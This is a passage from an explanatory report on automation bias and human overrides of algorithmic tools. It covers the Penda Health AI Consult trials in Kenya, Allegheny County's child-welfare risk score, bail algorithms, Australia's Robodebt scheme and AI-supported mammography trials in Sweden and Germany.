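Physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.22 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups and is unlikely to create a false one. But a systematic preference for fuller notes could create a false difference, because officers with the tool wrote longer notes.

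OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used, and ten worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded raters limit how much these interests could have shaped the results, but the interests are still a good reason to want an independent trial.

### The deaths

Any Penda employee can file a safety report when a patient comes to harm or nearly does. Staff filed 12 during the study, seven about patients whose officers had the tool and five about patients whose officers did not. Reviewers concluded that in six of the 12 cases, two of them fatal, harm might have been prevented or reduced if an officer had seen the model's warnings and acted on them.

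One was a young adult with chest pain and a racing heart, seen by an officer in the comparison group. The model had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them because the model was running in shadow mode.

The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. This infant's officer did have the tool, and the model produced several red alerts that recommended reassessing the baby's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unknown whether the officer ignored them, because the case came early in the first month, when red alerts did not display reliably and Penda did not yet record whether officers had acknowledged them.

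In three other cases from the group with the tool, the model failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have been given. Reviewers found no report in which the model's advice had created a new risk. Twelve reports are too few to compare the groups, and they include only harm that somebody noticed and wrote down.

### A trial that counted patients' outcomes

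The 2025 results attracted wide attention, but Okumu (2026) warned against celebrating before the evidence was complete, in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. Korom and colleagues had found no significant difference in how patients felt roughly a week after their visit. Of those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% were not feeling better after a visit with the tool, compared with 4.3% after a visit without it. About six in ten patients did not answer.

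Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger test of outcomes, published in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). The team enrolled patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after their visit.

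A patient counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, they returned to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event. Safety events included missed diagnoses, inappropriate prescriptions, late or missed referrals, life-threatening events and deaths. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the officer was in.

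Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Zimmerman, for example, had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without. The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by NPR refers to the adjusted odds, not the number of patients.

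The notes did improve. The family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating with the tool were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis, 1.71 times for the treatment plan and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes. The University of Birmingham based its headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, on these gains.

The trial was more independent than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and Agweyu and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in its design, analysis or publication. But OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

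### Why fewer errors did not mean fewer treatment failures

**The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.** Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented 13% of failures, matching the fall in treatment errors in the 2025 study, there would be about 12 fewer failures among the 4,693 patients. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two groups of this size by about 13. Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a 13% fall would take roughly 130,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR an estimate of 139,000. The plausible range in the trial's data ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which supports this explanation well. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

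**Most patients recover even when the officer makes a mistake.** In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits. In the trial, which began at the same clinics four days after that study ended, only 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors physicians find in notes must therefore have no effect that a follow-up call can detect within two weeks. Infections and fevers were the most common diagnoses in the trial (60% of patients), and many such illnesses clear up by themselves. A patient who gets an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold has received the wrong treatment but will probably feel better in a week. The trial could not determine which patients would have recovered without treatment.

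Better prescribing may lead some patients to seek further care elsewhere. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed.

**Officers often did not act fully on the alerts.** The family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases (72%). At most 232 of these were outright refusals, so in at least 484 the officer had followed the advice to some extent. Partly followed advice therefore accounted for more unjustified decisions than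 outright refusal did.

The same figures give a range for under-reliance. Of the 1,000 alerts, 918 were appropriate and 82 were neutral or inappropriate. Officers rejected 232 alerts, so they rejected between 150 and 232 of the appropriate ones, or 16–25%. This range excludes appropriate alerts that they followed only in part.

Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to see its effect under routine conditions. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study officers with the tool took three minutes longer than those without it. This suggests that officers in the trial spent less time on the alerts than those in the 2025 study, although the two studies may have timed visits differently. The trial's data clearly show that officers left good advice unused, but not how many treatment failures that advice would have prevented.

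**Physicians who rate notes cannot see the visit.** An officer prompted to record a patient's breathing rate may write a better note about the same examination. In the trial, ratings for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness rose by similar amounts, which could mean either that fuller notes made everything else look better or that care improved. Measures closer to what officers did mostly showed no difference. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the tool made them no more likely to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. However, these comparisons involved few patients and could easily have missed a real change. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which is hard to attribute to better note-taking, and Njeri's referral of the baby with the heart defect was clearly a change in care.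 The trial's data therefore don't settle whether the ratings rose because of better notes or better care.

The trial may also have missed a benefit for two reasons. Fourteen days is too short to see most of the harm from untreated high blood pressure or a missed heart defect. Some officers in the comparison group may have learned from AI Consult before the trial began, because Penda had offered the first version since 2024 and had just finished testing the second.

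The evidence lacks a comparison between the tool alone and the tool with Penda's coaching. A trial could randomly assign clinics to the tool alone, the tool with coaching, or no tool, then track serious illness as well as the quality of notes. It would need far more patients than Penda's 16 clinics could enrol in three months, but it could show whether getting officers to heed correct warnings also keeps their patients healthier.

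## A child-protection hotline where staff overrode faulty risk scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, staff on a child-protection hotline see a computer-generated risk score for the child before deciding whether to investigate a family. For about the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Researchers later used the fault to test whether staff had followed the wrong scores.

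An unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family and can be traumatic, while a missed case can leave a child in danger.

### What the staff see and decide

State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. For most other reports, which mainly allege neglect, staff choose whether to "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the home, or to screen it out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, gives them a risk score for these reports. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the process:

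1. A call screener takes the call, perhaps from a teacher or a relative, and looks up the family in county records.
2. The screener recommends whether to investigate and then runs the tool, which displays a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).
3. A supervisor reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision.

The first version of the tool combined two statistical models built from the county's records on welfare cases, crime, mental health and public benefits. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if staff screened the report in. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours, officials and courts do, so neither is the same as maltreatment.

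Staff saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report, with no explanation. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still screen it out but had to document the reasons.

### Wrong scores on the screen

The scores were faulty because live database queries sometimes returned zero instead of the real information, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the one on the screen. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which staff had a real choice.

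The researchers first checked that staff used the tool, because faulty scores would not affect staff who ignored them. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but they selected them differently. With the tool, they investigated 71% of reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, up from 58% before.

The main test compared reports with similar displayed scores. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. Staff were also about as likely to investigate the highest-risk reports when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when the score was correct.

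Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. That means they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels and at most 34% of the correct ones, a fairly small difference. A follow-up by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found a slight tendency towards automation bias on labelled reports. The extra step required to override a label may have contributed.

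Investigators' findings suggest that many of the corrections were sound. Among screened-in reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, and for 15% of the others. Investigators do not see the score, so they were not copying it. But they may have been reacting to the same family history as the hotline staff, and the comparison leaves out every family that staff screened out.

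De-Arteaga and colleagues judged staff against the score the model would have produced from correct data. Their results therefore show that staff can make up for missing data, but reveal much less about whether staff can tell when the model is wrong despite having the right data. Overriding individual scores also did not quickly expose the fault, which continued to affect other families.

### How staff knew better than the score

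De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff noticed the problem because they did not depend on the tool for their information. They had heard the allegation and could look up the correct history in the county's records, even if the tool had read a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective and could not test these explanations separately.

Later observations in the office support the first explanation. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). One screener described a high score that seemed to come from a father's record, although the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Others had seen scores rise because parents in a custody dispute kept reporting each other. In another case, staff decided to investigate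 despite a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score did not take into account.

Staff had little training in how the tool worked, so they taught themselves by guessing the score before running it, discussing surprising results with colleagues, and running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. The county had deliberately told them little because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

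Staff were often right about how the tool worked, but not always. They believed that adding people to a report raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but adding children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. A worker who misunderstands the tool may discount a correct score.

Staff were also less free to disagree than the written procedure suggests. An internal team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label, and some staff said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. Staff could comment on the form for overriding a score, but they said managers mostly ignored the comments or replied by explaining why the score was right, and some gave up commenting. But the county did listen at least once, adding the type of allegation to the model in 2018 because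 staff had asked for it.

Four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without the tool. The staff who coped with the fault in 2016 and 2017 had mostly learned to judge a report without a score, and nobody has tested whether newer staff would do as well.

### Racial gaps, and the tool in 2026

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had let the score decide, investigating every report that scored 15 or more. The county later gave them corrected data, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used in an *Extended Analysis* that changed some of the results. These are the corrected figures for the share of children whose reports led to an investigation:

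| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been much larger if decisions had followed the score alone, partly because more children of both races would have been investigated. But the relative difference would also have been larger, with Black children investigated 36% more often than white children, compared with 16% more often when staff used the tool.

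Some staff consciously tried to correct for racial bias in the reports and records, while others narrowed the racial gap without intending to. Nine of the 13 staff Cheng and colleagues interviewed thought the tool exaggerated the risk in families with long public records, which Black families are more likely to have. Cheng and colleagues watched one screener handle a report on a family that scored 20 after more than 50 contacts with public mental health services. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

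A smaller gap is an improvement only if staff still find the children who need help. In the original analysis, the score alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff decisions at predicting later removals and repeat reports. With the corrected data, staff decisions were 2 points more accurate than the score. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is more accurate.

The most recent study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), compares staff before and after the tool's introduction over a longer period, using reports from 2010 to 2020. They estimate that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from about 11, and roughly halved the gap in removals from home within three months. They also found fewer missed cases and fewer unnecessary investigations for both Black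 and white children, judging by later removals.

The reductions were concentrated among high-risk reports, where the tool makes investigation the default. Making it harder for staff to screen out these reports may therefore have reduced unequal treatment, which complicates the case for giving staff more freedom. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. Fogliato and colleagues, using data from a shorter period, found no significant change in racial disparities. Neither team found that introducing the tool had widened the disparities.

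Allegheny County still uses the tool, and supervisors can still override it, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The score now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). An American Civil Liberties Union analysis, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 502*, found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled members.

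### When overrides make decisions worse

Courts provide the strongest evidence against relying on human discretion. Many American judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, and may ignore it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' overrides in bail cases with what the algorithm would have achieved. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Letting every judge override freely would therefore reduce accuracy on average, but banning overrides would lose the contribution of the best judges.

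Overrides can also introduce bias. Fogliato and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to see risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more closely, so defendants with similar scores could be treated differently depending on the county.

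Some overrides, however, reflect a different aim rather than a mistaken prediction. Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing. The scores influenced sentences but did not clearly reduce reoffending, partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so they may have understood the prediction but had another aim. Hotline staff similarly told Kawakami and colleagues that they cared about a child's immediate safety, whereas the score was a two-year prediction. The false override rate is therefore hard to measure in either setting, because the tool's target is only part of what the decision-maker is trying to achieve.

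People may also follow advice selectively, when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, a set of three experiments in the Netherlands. In one, 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants in another experiment. The researchers tested them shortly after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

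Child protection has one randomised test of whether a risk score helps staff. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave staff at another agency access to a score for some reports and not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, access reduced hospital stays for child injuries and narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children. Only 4% of the children in that agency's system were Black, so the result on race may not apply in Allegheny. The experiment suggests that staff can use a score to improve a decision without always following it.

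### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, though not AI in the modern sense, shows what can happen when an automated calculation replaces the person who would have checked it. The Department of Human Services used tax records to look for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported, and it divided each person's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights. But recipients reported their income every fortnight, and many had irregular work.

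Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights of the tax year, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she was on benefits. Checking her payslips would show that she had reported her income correctly.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reported. The scheme was linked to several suicides, according to SBS. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, concluded in 2023 that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

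Staff had objected from the start. Macdonald (2023) writes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing. Other employees told the commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. In *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, Mulgan (2024) blames the heads of in-house legal divisions for not passing on their own lawyers' doubts.

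The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In 2018 the head of the department raised concerns about its lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026). Yet the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024). The scheme was unlawful, and the government settled with its victims in 2020 for A$1.2 billion.

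### What made overriding possible

The Allegheny staff had information that did not come from the score. If they had seen only the tool's summary of a family's history, the false zeros would have misled them. Robodebt's calculation discarded information about when a person had earned the money, which could have exposed its errors. The Conversation reported that the department eventually told staff to seek additional proof of a debt, which restored an independent source of information.

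Allegheny's supervisors also had the authority to act on what they knew, because they made the final decision on each discretionary report and could overrule even a mandatory label. Robodebt's staff could complain about averaging but could not stop it. An option to cancel individual debts would have helped some people, but because averaging was unlawful for everybody, someone needed the power to halt it entirely.

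Reading the records takes time. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool in an hour and a half, about six minutes each, after a screener had collected the information. That is a short time for a decision about a child, but it was enough to read a report. Robodebt automated the step at which an official would have examined the evidence, so no one had to set aside time to examine it.

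Allegheny's managers and Robodebt's leaders differed less in how they treated objections than the outcomes suggest. Allegheny's managers watched override rates and often dismissed comments on the score, which could eventually discourage the overrides that protected families from the fault. But they left the final decision with supervisors, changed the model in response to at least one request, and gave outside researchers the data on their own mistake. Robodebt's leaders, by contrast, kept the scheme running for three years after it became a public controversy.

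These are only two cases, and they differ in many other ways, including the law, the politics and the money at stake, so they cannot show how much each condition mattered. In Allegheny, even staff with good information and the authority to overrule the tool left its fault in place for about a year and a half, because each of them judged one family at a time. Finding such a fault requires someone to look at many cases together. The national body that the Royal Commission recommended to monitor and audit automated decisions in government could do this.

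## Breast screening: wrong advice in a reading test, better results in a Swedish trial

The Allegheny hotline staff could correct faulty scores because they had information that was missing from the score. A radiologist reading a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) has less additional information, because the AI system examines the same image. In a 2023 experiment, radiologists often followed wrong advice. Yet in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI detected more cancers than screening without it. The two studies' results may differ because of how the trial divided the work between radiologists and AI, but a lower rate of wrong advice could also account for much of the difference.

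### A reading test with planted errors

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen its suggestions themselves (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images that helps doctors decide on the next step. The suggested category was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

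| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for an average of more than 15 years, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

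Because the experiment compares each radiologist's ratings under right and wrong advice, differences between radiologists cannot explain the drop. But the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same 12 images without one. If those images were harder than the rest, their difficulty caused some of the drop.

A Swedish test on ear infections shows how much it can matter to compare results with and without AI advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 pictures of eardrums, first alone and then with invented AI advice that was wrong for three of them. The wrong advice lowered accuracy on those three from 41% to 25%. Accuracy on the other 18 rose from 67% to 83% (or 78%, based on the paper's counts of individual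 decisions).

In Hedman and colleagues' study, scores on the two sets of pictures differed by 58 points with advice, but they had already differed by 26 points before anyone saw any. The wrong advice lowered scores by 16 points. The most experienced doctors scored highest under wrong advice, at 36%, but they had also started highest, at 56%, and they lost about as many points as the students. Experience may have helped Dratsch's radiologists in the same way, by making them better readers to begin with.

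There are other reasons not to apply Dratsch's percentages to a clinic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the advice was wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. For instance, BI-RADS has separate categories for a normal breast and a harmless finding, but a woman in either returns to routine screening.

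Average accuracy depends heavily on how often the advice is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of the mammograms correctly when 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. With the same bias but wrong advice only 2% of the time, they would get 78.5% right. That is almost as good as their average would be with a perfect system, although they would still misjudge four out of five of the mammograms with wrong advice.

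An AI system can also mislead radiologists when it marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is an omission error, like those Skitka's students made when their cockpit aid gave no warning. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it is in practice.

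Dratsch suggested displaying the system's confidence, teaching users how it reaches its conclusions, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from displaying confidence or explanations across many experiments. General distrust of machines may not help either, because in another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice did about as much damage when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

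### How the Swedish trial shared out the reading

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, and breast radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could show where the second reader was needed. Between April 2021 and December 2022 it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI, which worked as follows:

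1. The software analyses the mammogram and gives it a risk score from 1 to 10, as Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* describes.
2. A mammogram with low or intermediate risk goes to one radiologist, and one with high risk goes to two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* sets out this rule.
3. The software marks suspicious areas on the image to help the radiologists, who still make the final decision.

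This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Double reading of 100 mammograms takes 200 readings, so a 44% reduction leaves 112. Every mammogram needs at least one reading, so these figures imply that only about 12 in 100 went to a second radiologist.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with earlier results that Sánchez reports.

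| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests (first 80,033 participants) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 participants) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

A false positive is a recall that finds no cancer. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, so AI found more cancers without recalling more healthy women.

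Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse than standard reading, meaning that it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. The plausible range was from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI narrowly met this standard, but the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The claim of fewer missed cancers in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is therefore too confident.

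The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). This is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues describe these counts without formally testing the differences.

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening detects, with interval cancers counted as misses. Its rise was statistically significant, but mostly because AI reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the additional cancers would either have been found later, in which case finding them early may have helped, or would never have caused harm. Detecting the latter is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they do not need. Lund University reports that the additional cancers were mostly small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that many were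 worth finding. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Automation bias may well have affected the radiologists in the trial. Women were assigned to AI reading at random, so the AI group's results already include any harm from the bias, and they were still at least as good as those from standard reading. However, the results don't show how often radiologists noticed a wrong AI score, so a hospital cannot infer from them that its own radiologists will notice one.

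### German clinics that chose when to use AI

Trials often run under better conditions than ordinary clinics. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of AI in routine use at 12 German screening sites. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could use a viewer with or without AI. A woman counted towards the AI group if either radiologist used the AI viewer.

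The German software tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram to be clear. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. Dratsch's readers, by contrast, had the AI's suggestion while they made their rating.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 18% (95% confidence interval 6% to 31%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000, compared with 38.3 without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

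Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts in which the AI disagreed with their reading, and they accepted 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all cancers in the AI group, though the other radiologist might have spotted some of them anyway. Radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms to a consensus meeting although the software had tagged them as normal. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Accepted alerts therefore led to one cancer diagnosis for every 2.7 recalls, compared with one for every 95 when radiologists overrode a normal tag.

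Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, detection would still have been 17% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. These mammograms were more than half the total, and on these figures, having people read them contributed very little to detection. But the follow-up was too short for the data to include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Nobody yet knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts concerned a real cancer, either.

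The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose when to use AI, and their choices were not random. Some used the AI viewer to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images of a woman's breasts together for much of the study, and notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other during consensus meetings. This switching left more of the difficult cases in the group without AI. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported difference depends on the statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues tested that correction in several ways and the result held, but some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

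More than half of the additional cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become invasive. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern than in the Swedish MASAI trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) warns that non-randomised studies like PRAIM give the more precise estimates of improved detection, and treats MASAI as the more reliable guide. PRAIM is still a useful check, since it shows no sign that the benefits disappear in everyday practice.

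### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Some of the alerts rejected in Germany may have been right. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that professional radiologists in an experiment relied too little on AI. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's background did. A version of the paper from August 2026 reaches the same conclusion.

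They attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists, who gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, as if it came from a separate test.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then flags the scan, and it flags patients with the disease eight times as often as patients without it. If the flag is independent of what the radiologist saw, she should multiply her odds by eight, which gives 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. If she gives the AI too little weight, she might only double her odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

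But the AI may have flagged the scan because of the same shadow. Among patients with that shadow, the flag might be only 1.5 times as common in those who have the disease as in those who don't, so the probability of disease would be 27%. A radiologist who multiplies the odds by eight has counted the shadow twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore stop them giving it too little weight but make this double counting worse.

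Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid the mistakes they make when combining the AI's opinion with their own, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. The AI would take the cases where its prediction is reliable enough, and radiologists would take the rest, particularly those where the patient's background matters, since the AI lacks that information.

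Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, later developed the idea with the cardiologist Eric Topol. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes a version in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. Rajpurkar has also called for new ways to certify such systems, possibly through independent bodies, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Certification would be necessary because no radiologist would see the scans on which the AI was confidently wrong.

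MASAI did not test this proposal. Every woman's mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist, who had the software's marks to help. Agarwal and colleagues would mostly avoid this kind of assisted reading, but it worked well in MASAI. Their result came from an experiment rather than a screening programme, so assisted reading may do better in practice than they expect, at least for a narrow task where the radiologist can quickly inspect the marked area. PRAIM's calculation of what would happen if normal mammograms were left unread is closer to their proposal and supports it, but radiologists did read those mammograms.

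### How much depends on the division of work

American clinics widely bought computer-aided detection for mammograms well before current AI, but Lehman and colleagues reported in 2015 that it had not brought the expected benefit. Ciurescu and colleagues explain that the older systems marked too many harmless spots, and that in a large study of community practice these systems did not improve accuracy and worsened it on some measures. Radiologists may have learned to ignore the marks, as Parasuraman and Riley's operators learned to ignore their alarms. PRAIM's radiologists, by contrast, saw an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, and about one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis.

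The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that the division of work matters as much as the bias of individual readers. MASAI's radiologists did 44% fewer readings without missing more cancers because they used the software's score to reserve second readings for the women at highest risk. But removing a reader cannot in itself find more cancers, so the additional detection presumably came from the software's marks and scores, which makes it a result of good advice as much as of good organisation.

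Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI has also worked. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which Eisemann and colleagues summarise, detection was 4% higher than with two radiologists and recalls were 4% lower. Detection rose more in MASAI (29%) and PRAIM (18%), but the arrangement may not be the reason, because the studies also differed in their software, designs and patients.

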